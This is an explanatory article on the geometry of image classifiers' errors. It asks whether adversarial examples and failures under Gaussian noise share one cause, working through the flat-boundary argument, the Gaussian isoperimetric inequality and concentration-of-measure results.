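# Do adversarial examples and random-noise failures in image classifiers share one cause?

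## Adversarial examples, noise failures and the claim that links them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled pictures and make few mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. Two kinds of disturbance make them fail much more often. An attacker who can run computations on the network can find a change, usually too faint for a person to see, that switches its answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, also causes wrong answers. Researchers mostly studied these failures separately until Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that both come from one fact about where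 a classifier's mistakes lie.

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, choosing the direction to push the network towards a mistake. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

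Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) give an example of a failure under noise in *Robustness of classifiers*. They started with a photograph that the network VGG-F labelled "cauliflower", picked a random direction of change, and enlarged the change until the label switched to "artichoke". The grain in the resulting picture is clearly visible. They also computed the smallest change that would switch the label, which produced "artichoke" too. According to their theory, the random change is about 400 times as large as the smallest one.

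### Images as points, and the mistakes around them

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions. A photograph from ImageNet, a collection of larger pictures, is a point in 150,528 dimensions at a common input size.

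A change to an image is then a step from one point to another, and its size depends on the measure. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the step, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. A change of 8/255 in every value, a common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, has an l-infinity norm of 0.031 but an l2 norm of 1.74, because the l2 norm combines the changes to thousands of values.

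Gaussian noise of level σ adds to every value an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. How far does it move the image? The squared length of the step is a sum of n squared random numbers, each of which averages σ², so the sum averages nσ² and the length comes to about σ√n. With thousands of terms, large and small ones balance out, and the length varies by only about 0.7σ from one noisy copy to the next. At σ = 0.1 a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 5.54 from the original, and almost every copy lies between 5.3 and 5.8. In three dimensions the same noise would move a point by about 0.17. Noisy copies of an image therefore sit near the surface of a sphere around it, with practically none close to the centre. (The arithmetic describes the noise before any clipping of values that leave the range from 0 to 1.)

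The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes. The error set, which Ford and colleagues call E, contains every input the classifier labels wrongly. Both kinds of robustness are properties of E. The distance to the nearest error is the length of the smallest step from an image into E, measured in the l2 norm unless stated otherwise. A classifier withstands attacks of size ε on an image if that distance exceeds ε. The noise error rate μ is the share of noisy copies of an image, at a given σ, that fall inside E. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes adversarial robustness as worst-case performance and corruption robustness as average-case performance. Corruption robustness covers accuracy under noise, blur, fog and other ordinary damage.

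To call a classifier's answer for an altered picture wrong, somebody has to decide the picture's correct label. Ford and colleagues assume throughout that the alteration does not change the label, so a noisy frog is still a frog. This is hardly controversial for an attacker's tiny changes, but for noise it depends on the level, and distance from the original is a poor guide. At σ = 0.4, a noisy CIFAR-10 image lies about 22 from the original. Two random points in the space of such images lie about 22.6 apart, by a formula that *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses as a yardstick. Only a person looking at the noisy image can therefore settle whether it still shows a frog. The assumption also applies only near the original picture. Real photographs of trucks lie somewhere beyond the boundary between "frog" and "truck",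 so "truck" is an error there only for altered versions of the frog picture.

### Finding errors and training against them

Computing the exact distance to the nearest error is intractable for large networks, so researchers search for errors instead. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard form of this search, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near the image and calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It then changes each value slightly in the direction that increases the loss. If the result is outside the allowed distance from the image, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats these steps. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step of this kind,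 produced the panda image that the network classified as a gibbon. The distance to any error PGD finds is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but if PGD finds none, one may still exist within the allowed distance.

Adversarial training runs such an attack during training and teaches the network to give the altered images their original labels. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested searches. The inner search finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer search finds network weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Gaussian augmentation is simpler. For each training image, Ford and colleagues choose a noise level at random between 0 and a ceiling such as 0.4, add noise at that level and keep the label, without searching for the network's weak points.

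### Pockets or straight lines

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought adversarial examples in neural networks to wide notice. They were strange because networks tolerated random changes to an image much better than small, deliberately chosen ones. On handwritten digits, an attack drove a network's error rate to 100%, while random noise of the same average size gave an error rate of 2.2%. Even with noise at σ = 1, as large as the whole range of a pixel value, a network still labelled 51% of the digits correctly.

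Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might form a set of extremely low probability that is nonetheless "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies close to nearly every image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers correctly when the number is irrational and wrongly when it is rational. A number picked at random is irrational with probability one, so random tests would almost surely find no errors. Yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Applied to images, this is the idea that errors lie in "pockets" scattered everywhere but too small to hit by chance.

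If the pockets were real, the two failures would be largely unrelated, since an attacker could find errors that random noise would almost never reach. But the analogy cannot hold literally. A standard network computes a continuous function of the pixel values, so any point where a wrong class clearly has the highest score is surrounded by a small ball of points that are misclassified in the same way, and Gaussian noise has a nonzero chance of landing in that ball. Tanay and Griffin raise the more practical objection that nobody had identified a mechanism by which training would create pockets.

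Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first detailed alternative, the linear explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η the change, the score of the altered image is w·x + w·η. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε shifts the score most by matching the sign of every weight. The shift is then εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values, so it grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical shift is only about εm√n. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's shift is then about 55 times the random one. On this account, a network can be steady under noise and fragile under attack without any pockets. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved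 in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) that the gap grows as the square root of the dimension for linear classifiers, and the 2016 paper with the cauliflower extended this result to boundaries that curve only a little.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. When they moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the misclassified images formed one continuous stretch. Adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another. Among digits that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. If the errors came from isolated pockets, separately trained models would not be expected to agree like this.

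The linear explanation has problems of its own. Tanay and Griffin point out that the ordinary score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to it. When they enlarged digit images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no fainter. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks behave less linearly along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the explanation's premise. This objection does not apply to every account based on flatness. Ford and colleagues assume only that the boundary, the surface where two scores are equal, is nearly flat. The boundary can be nearly flat even if the scores bend many times between it and an image.

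### The 2019 claim and its three parts

The version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019) calls adversarial examples and noise failures "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Networks misclassify a small but nonzero share of the noisy copies of an image. In thousands of dimensions, if the region of errors has a flat boundary and contains even 1% of those copies, it must come much closer to the image than the copies themselves are. With noise of σ = 0.1, it comes within 0.23 of the image, while the noisy copies lie 5.54 away. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples occur at about the distance expected from networks' error rates in noise if the boundary is flat, so explaining them doesn't require a boundary with an unusual shape.

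"The same underlying phenomenon" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The claim that adversarial examples and noise failures share one cause can mean that one boundary governs both. On this reading, the errors that noise produces and the errors that PGD finds belong to the same region, whose edge is flat enough that the noise error rate predicts the distance to the nearest error. This is a stronger claim than that both failures depend on the error set, which is true by definition. Researchers can test the stronger claim by measuring the noise error rate and the distance separately on many images and several networks, then comparing the results with the prediction. It would fail for a network that almost never errs in noise but still has errors close to the image, for instance because a thin spike of the error set extends towards the image.

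The claim can also mean that reducing one failure reduces the other. A shared boundary makes this likely but does not guarantee it, because training can change the boundary's shape as well as its distance. Testing this requires training against each failure and measuring the effect on the other. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training with random noise gave little or no protection against adversarial examples. Their digit network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training, while two versions trained with noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. However, the noise was not Gaussian, and digits are unusually simple images. The outcome may also depend on the type of corruption. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) disputes that robustness to adversarial changes carries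 over to common corruptions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers further but limited counter-evidence. When its experimenters compressed a network's internal representation, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while adversarial robustness stayed uniformly low. The evidence is limited because adversarial robustness was already so low that it had little room to fall.

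The most ambitious version of the claim is that a single cause puts the boundary so close to the data. Ford and colleagues take the noise error rate as given and work out how near the errors must be. They don't explain why a well-trained network errs in noise at all. Possible explanations include linearity, a boundary that tilts towards the data (as Tanay and Griffin propose) and reliance on features that predict the class but break under small changes. To establish any of these, an experiment would have to alter the suspected cause, hold the rest of the network as fixed as possible, and find that both the noise error rate and the distance to the nearest error change. Salvatore and colleagues have since proposed another cause, the high dimensionality of the classes a network learns. The inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the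 3,072 dimensions, while by the same measure natural images of a class spread over about 10, so any picture lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes withstood attacks better. But the networks also differed in other ways, so this correlation doesn't establish the cause, and Salvatore and colleagues still call adversarial examples "a phenomenon with mysterious origins".

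## The flat-boundary argument: how an error rate in noise fixes the distance to the nearest error

If the same boundary produces both kinds of failure and is flat near a given image, the error rate in noise exactly determines the distance from that image to the nearest error, regardless of the network's other properties. Ford and colleagues based their 2019 claim on this relation, which takes only a few lines to derive.

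### From the error rate to the distance

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a clean image x₀. In the flat-boundary model, the error set is the half-space beyond a plane at distance d from x₀. Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, pointing from x₀ toward it. A change z to the image causes an error exactly when it moves the image at least d in the direction of u, which means u·z ≥ d, so movement parallel to the plane has no effect, however large it is.

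Let z be Gaussian noise of level σ. It affects the classifier's answer only through u·z = u₁z₁ + … + uₙzₙ, which is Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. Its mean is 0 and its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. So although the noise adds 3,072 random numbers to a CIFAR-10 image, u·z varies only as much as the noise in a single pixel value, whatever the number of pixels or the direction of the plane.

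The noise error rate is therefore the probability that a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ exceeds d. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t. Then

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through the case of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far. The formula also gives 0.23 in three dimensions, but there a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error, and the result would not seem odd.

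Since the noisy copies lie near the surface of a sphere, one can picture the plane slicing off a cap, and μ is roughly the cap's share of the surface. To slice 1% off an ordinary sphere, a plane must pass 98% of the way out from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole, and the plane that cuts off 1% passes only 4.2% of the way out. (The sphere is a good stand-in for the noise only in high dimensions. The formula is exact in any number.)

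The distance to a misclassified noisy copy is thus a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error. An attacker can move the image straight towards the plane, but noise also moves it sideways. In the worked example, a misclassified copy has moved 0.27 towards the plane on average, just far enough to cross it, and more than 5.5 sideways.

Fawzi and colleagues' 2015 paper gives a toy case where the boundary really is flat. Each image shows one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that sums the pixel values labels every image correctly, but only because of this brightness difference. An attacker can defeat it by shifting every pixel by a, which is a change of length a√n for an image with n pixels. They set a so that this length stayed at 0.1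 as the images grew. They calculated that random noise had to be at least 15 times as long as the attack to cause errors 1% of the time at 2,500 pixels. The flat-boundary formula gives about 21 times.

The derivation also covers Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, with the noise's standard deviation along u replacing σ. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) treats this general case. Noise that moves an image only parallel to the boundary never causes an error, however strong it is.

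### What larger distances require

A Gaussian's tail shrinks very fast, so increasing the distance even modestly requires a far lower error rate. The table applies the formula at σ = 0.6, the strongest noise for which Ford and colleagues discuss the relation. The second column gives the distance for the same error rate at σ = 0.1.

| Distance to the nearest error at σ = 0.6 | Equivalent distance at σ = 0.1 | Noise error rate required | Roughly one error in |
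|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 21 copies |
| 1.4 | 0.23 | 1% | 100 copies |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.043% | 2,300 copies |
| 3.0 | 0.50 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million copies |
| 4.0 | 0.67 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 76 billion copies |
| 5.0 | 0.83 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 25 quadrillion copies |

Ford and colleagues make the last row's point with rounder numbers. For the nearest error to be more than 5 away, the error rate at σ = 0.6 must be below 10⁻¹⁵. A distance of 5 is small on ImageNet. When they searched for the changes of up to that length that most altered a picture by a standard similarity score, people could still barely see them. Yet a network they trained on noise at σ = 0.6 mislabelled 40% of test images at that noise level. They conclude that substantial l2 robustness on ImageNet will probably require a network that is almost perfect in heavy noise, or one whose boundary is far from flat.

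An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is too small to confirm by sampling, so Ford and colleagues fix the error rate μ at 1% and look for the noise level at which each image reaches it. The formula then converts that noise level into a predicted distance to the nearest error.

The choice of a 1% error rate would not matter if the boundary were perfectly flat. A plane at distance 0.23 implies an error rate of about two in a million at σ = 0.05, 1% at σ = 0.1 and 12% at σ = 0.2, so calculating the distance from any of these pairs gives 0.23. But the flat-boundary model must fail in very strong noise, because a plane with the clean image on its correct side can never put more than half of the noisy copies on the wrong side, while a ten-class network reduced to guessing is wrong about 90% of the time.

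Engineers use the same relation in the opposite direction, to estimate how often a structure will fail. In the first-order reliability method, they describe uncertain quantities such as soil strength by standard Gaussian variables and find the nearest combination of values at which the structure fails. They then convert its distance β into a probability as if the boundary between safe and failing combinations were flat. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) gives an example with β = 2.74 and a failure probability of 0.00307, which is Φ(−2.74). It also notes that the method loses accuracy when the boundary curves strongly near the nearest failure point or when there are several such points. Both caveats apply to classifiers. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon apply reliability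 estimation to neural networks, using adversarial attacks to direct random sampling towards rare failures. Their method works on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 but cannot handle images as large as ImageNet's.

### Random directions and partly random attacks

In "Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise" (2016), Fawzi and colleagues take the distance to the boundary as given and calculate how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. (They write d for the dimension, but here n is the dimension and d is the distance.) A step of length t in direction v moves the image t(u·v) closer to a flat boundary, so it reaches the boundary when t = d/(u·v). The squares of v's n components add up to 1, so for a random v the size of u·v is typically about 1/√n. The random step must therefore be about √n times as long as the worst-case one.

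The step needed to cross the boundary varies widely around √n·d, because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. It exceeds 1.5√n·d for half of all random directions and 16√n·d for one in twenty. The 2016 theorem accounts for this spread with two constants, ζ₁ and ζ₂. For a single flat boundary and a 90% guarantee, the resulting range is 0.31 to 33 times √n·d. Fixing an error rate gives a much narrower range. By the 2015 theorem, noise that causes errors 1% of the time has a length between 0.31 and 1.07 times √n·d, and the exact formula gives 0.43.

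The two groups draw different conclusions from the same geometry, and the equation supports both. Fawzi and colleagues call the factor √n a "blessing of dimensionality" because a classifier can withstand noise even when its boundary is very close to the input. Ford and colleagues treat the few errors that noise does cause as evidence that the boundary must be close.

The main novelty of the 2016 paper is a case between random noise and attack, called semi-random noise. In this case, m directions are chosen at random, and the attacker looks for the smallest change that causes an error using only combinations of those directions. The best step follows the part of u that lies within the m chosen directions. That part has a squared length of about m/n, so each unit of movement advances the image only about √(m/n) toward the boundary, and the attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as long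 as the unrestricted one. Setting m = 1 gives the random case, and m = n gives the ordinary attack. The required length also varies less as m grows. With about 250 or more directions, it is within roughly 13% of √(n/m)·d at the same guarantee.

If m = 0.01n, the factor is √100 = 10. On ImageNet, this attacker can use only about 1,500 of 150,528 directions, yet needs a change only ten times as long as the worst-case one. Fawzi and colleagues point out that such a change may still be invisible, and they demonstrated this by hiding a message in a picture. The attacker could use only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes, which gave one direction for every 228 dimensions. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple". For a random set of directions of that size, the theory gives a factor of 15,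 though the researchers acknowledge that the words do not form a truly random set.

How much larger a perturbation must be when an attacker controls only some of the pixel values depends on the norm. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derive this dependence for a linear classifier and find that it also holds for trained networks. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the values needs a perturbation ten times as large in the l2 norm, as in the 2016 theory, and a hundred times as large in the l-infinity norm. The l-infinity norm caps the change to each value, so 1% of the values can produce only about 1% of the shift in the classifier's score, whereas an l2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on the available values.

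The gap between random and worst-case changes also depends on the norm. Franceschi and colleagues show that in l-infinity it depends on how a linear classifier spreads its weights, too. If the classifier uses a single pixel value, an attacker has no advantage over random noise, because there are no changes to coordinate across pixels. If it spreads its weights evenly over all n pixel values, the gap is again of order √n.

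### How flat the boundary has to be

The boundary of a neural network is not a plane, and the argument can tolerate only slight bending because noise moves the image so far sideways, parallel to the plane. A sphere of radius R curves away from a plane that touches it by about s²/2R at a sideways distance s. With s = 5.54, as on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, that is about 15/R. To keep the bend below a tenth of the 0.23 distance to the boundary, R must be at least about 670, which is roughly 12 times the corner-to-corner length of the whole space of CIFAR-10 images (55).

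This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the boundary bends the same way in every direction. If it bends towards the image in some directions and away in others, the effects largely cancel, because random noise moves the image by similar amounts in all directions. The noise error rate then depends more on the average curvature than on the greatest, so a boundary can curve sharply in a few directions without changing the rate much.

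Fawzi and colleagues prove their 2016 result from the greatest curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on one side, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A plane has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. Their condition is

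κd ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/n),

where d is the distance to the boundary with the class in question. Classes whose boundaries are too far away to matter are exempt. If the condition holds, the smallest harmful change within the random directions is still √(n/m) times the worst-case one, up to the same constants and a further factor between 0.875 and 1.45. The ratio m/n appears because an attacker with fewer directions must travel further sideways, where a curved boundary has departed more from the plane.

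For pure noise (m = 1), even if ζ₂ were 1, the condition would require the smallest radius on CIFAR-10 to be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary, or about 3,600 for a distance of 0.23. But ζ₂ is about 1,090 at m = 1 for the 90% guarantee used above, which raises the required radius to nearly four million. No one has shown that a trained network meets this condition.

The researchers' own evidence concerns larger m. They drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers near randomly chosen images. The boundaries looked almost straight except where those of different classes met, which the condition allows because it treats each pair of classes separately. They used the curvature in one set of slices to check the condition and found that it held when m was about 0.001n, or some 150 directions on ImageNet. They add that the theorem's κ is the largest curvature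 over the whole boundary, not the curvature in a slice. The theorem's premise is therefore plausible for mildly adversarial noise but unsupported for purely random noise. Its conclusion may still hold for purely random noise, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but this has to be checked by measurement.

The proof also requires a smooth boundary, which many networks lack. Networks built from piecewise-linear units have boundaries made of flat facets that meet at creases. A ball that lies on the narrower side of a crease cannot touch the crease, so κ is infinite.

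Franceschi and colleagues avoid both problems with a condition they call "locally approximately flat". It requires only that, throughout the region the noise reaches, the boundary lie between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d from the image. The boundary can crease or bend sharply between these planes. With γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, a boundary at distance 0.23 gives an error rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Conversely, an error rate of 1% means the nearest error is between 0.21 and 0.26 away. Their results still hold if a small share of the points near the image fall on the wrong side of the planes. The condition suits the argument better than a limit on κ, but it still assumes near-flatness at distances more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error.

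### What follows without the plane

The formula is exact when the errors fill a half-space, so a flat boundary, the simplest possible, can produce both a 1% error rate in noise and an error 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. Besides flatness, the argument assumes only that the noise is Gaussian and leaves the correct label unchanged.

The nearest error can still be close when the boundary is not a single plane. A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, and its errors might lie behind nine planes at right angles to one another. If the planes were equally distant and together produced the 1% error rate, each would contribute an error rate of about 0.11%, and the nearest error would be 0.31 away instead of 0.23. With a thousand such planes it would be 0.43 away, still far closer to the image than the noisy copies are.

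Unless the boundary is assumed to be flat, the error rate in noise around a clean image gives almost no information about the distance from that image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier labels every point within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image correctly and every point further away wrongly. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that ball, so the error rate is the same as in the worked example, but the nearest error is 5.71 away. If the errors instead form a thin spike, its tip can almost touch the image while the error rate in noise stays practically zero. A related bound holds for error sets of any shape, but it limits the distance to the nearest error from typical noisy copies, not from the clean image.

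## What the geometry of Gaussian noise proves for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for error sets of any shape. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved it in 1974, and Christer Borell published an independent proof in 1975. Ford and colleagues use it to show that if a classifier mislabels even a small share of an image's noisy copies, most of the other copies lie very close to an error.

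### Half-spaces grow the slowest

The oldest isoperimetric problem is to find the plot of land that needs the least fence for a given area, and the solution is a circle. If a plot is widened by a small distance ε on all sides, the added strip has an area of roughly ε times the length of the fence, so a circle gains the least area among plots of the same size.

The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Take all the sets that a noisy copy of an image hits with the same probability μ, and widen each by ε. The set that gains the least probability is a half-space. In symbols, let x be a noisy copy at noise level σ, and let d(x, E) be its distance to the nearest point of the error set E. Then for every ε ≥ 0,

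P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

and the two sides are equal when E is a half-space. E can otherwise have any number of pieces, holes or wrinkles.

Ford and colleagues turn this into a bound on the median. Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, so that half of the copies lie within ε* of E. Setting ε = ε* makes the left side ½, which gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε*/σ) ≤ ½. Because Φ always increases and Φ(0) = ½, the expression inside the brackets cannot exceed 0. Therefore

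ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

(This applies when μ is below one half. If at least half of the copies are errors themselves, the median distance is simply 0.)

The right-hand side is the flat-boundary formula again. When the boundary is flat, noise is as likely to move an image towards it as away from it, so the median distance from the noisy copies to the boundary equals the clean image's distance.

At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. For comparison, two noisy copies of the same CIFAR-10 image are typically 7.8 apart. Lowering the error rate to one in a million raises the limit on the median distance only to 0.48, and a median of 1 would require an error rate below 10⁻²³. A classifier must therefore make almost no errors in noise to withstand attacks on noisy images. Even a very low error rate doesn't guarantee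 robustness, though, because tiny error regions scattered everywhere could lie close to every copy even if noise almost never landed in one. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the distance, but the networks that Ford and colleagues measured come close to it.

The same inequality applies to the set of correctly classified points. If 99% of the noisy copies are classified correctly, at least 90% of the misclassified copies lie within 0.08 of a point that the classifier gets right.

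### Why a flat boundary is the best case

The original proofs start from a result by Paul Lévy about spheres. Among all patches that cover the same share of a sphere's surface, a round cap gains the least area when widened by a given distance. The link to Gaussian noise comes from a random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, where N is far larger than n. As N grows, the point's first n coordinates behave more and more like independent standard Gaussian numbers. An error set E with probability μ therefore corresponds to the patch of points whose first n coordinates fall in E, which covers a share μ of the sphere.

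Dropping coordinates never moves two points farther apart, so if a point on the sphere lies within ε of the patch, its first n coordinates lie within ε of E. The probability of landing within ε of E is therefore at least the share of the sphere that the patch covers after being widened by ε. By Lévy's result, that share is at least as large as the share covered by a cap that starts at the same size and is widened by the same amount. A cap contains the points whose first coordinate exceeds some value. In the limit it corresponds to a half-space, and widening it moves the half-space's boundary by ε.

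Changing the shape of the error region can move the nearest error further from the clean image but closer to its typical noisy copy. Suppose the errors lie behind two parallel planes on opposite sides of the image, each accounting for an error rate of 0.5%. At σ = 0.1, each plane is 0.26 from the clean image, slightly further than the single plane at 0.23. But a noisy copy that moves away from one plane moves towards the other, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error falls to 0.19.

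### Noisy copies and the clean image

The inequality limits only the distance from noisy copies, and the distance from the clean image can be very different. The table compares the two distances for six error sets on CIFAR-10, again at σ = 0.1.

| Error set | Noise error rate | Distance from the clean image | Median distance from a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 1% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
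| Two opposite half-spaces | 1% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| A thousand half-spaces at right angles | 1% | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Everything beyond a sphere of radius 5.71 | 1% | 5.71 | 0.17 |
| Everything beyond a sphere of radius 5.3 | 99.97% | 5.3 | 0 |
| A needle of radius 1 that starts beside the image | below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 4.5 |

The needle is a straight rod of radius 1 that begins 0.01 from the clean image and extends outwards forever. An attacker who knows its direction needs only an almost imperceptible change to reach it. Noise practically never hits it, because noise moves the image about 5.54 sideways from the rod's axis, and a noisy copy would have to stay within 1 of the axis to land inside. The rod doesn't need to be very thin for noise to miss it. This one is two hundred times as wide as its distance from the image, and the noise error rate is still below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰.

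The opposite happens when the classifier is wrong everywhere outside a sphere of radius 5.3 around the clean image. Almost all noisy copies lie outside it, so nearly every copy is an error. Yet an attacker must change the clean image by at least 5.3 to fool the classifier.

Neither case contradicts the theorem, which allows rare exceptions. The clean image is a single point at the centre of the noise, where there are practically no noisy copies. Adding distances through a typical copy gives no better bound on how far the clean image is from an error than the misclassified copies already give. The typical copy lies within 0.23 of an error and 5.54 from the clean image, so the clean image lies within 5.77 of an error, but the misclassified copies are only about 5.54 from it.

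Ford and colleagues write that a non-zero error rate in noise "logically implies" that small adversarial perturbations of noisy images exist. For clean images, they rely instead on measurements that agree with the flat-boundary model.

### When the images themselves are concentrated

A theorem of the same kind would cover clean images if their distribution had concentration of measure, which means that almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. A classifier that mislabelled 1% of ordinary test images would then have an error close to almost every image.

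*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task with this property, in which a classifier must tell whether a random point came from a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. Of all error sets that cover a given share of the inner sphere, a cap is furthest from the other points on average. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap with share μ starts only about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n from the equator. For any classifier with a fixed error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most of order 1/√n. In 500 dimensions with a 1% error rate, that distance is at most about 0.10.

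Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that could move points only along their own sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With an error rate of one in ten million, too low to show up reliably in such a test, the average distance to the nearest error could be at most about 0.23. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Where they could measure the error rate, the average distance was always close to the theoretical maximum.

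Errors are not inevitable in this task. A network whose decision boundary could only be an ellipsoid separated the spheres perfectly after training on 50 million points, and it had no adversarial examples. After training on one million, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. For a typical point, the effects of the axes that were too long and too short cancelled out, so the network almost always gave the right answer. An attacker could still find errors by moving a point along the axes with the wrong length.

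In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the result from spheres to every concentrated distribution. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than a distance b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. They proved that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

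To see why, suppose at least half of the inputs lie further than b from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of inputs lie within b of these inputs. The errors make up more than α(b), so at least one error lies within b of one of these inputs, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within b of an error. Applying the definition again, all but a share α(c) of inputs lie within b + c of an error.

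How small b can be depends on the distribution. For many standard distributions, including the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a sphere, α(b) shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of exp(−kb²n), where k is a constant and distances are scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. Changes of order 1/√n are then enough. The theorem also covers inputs whose values are independent, if distance is the number of values changed. For 3,072 independent values and an error rate of 1%, changing at most 169 values would turn 99% of inputs into errors. However, the pixel values of a photograph are far from independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

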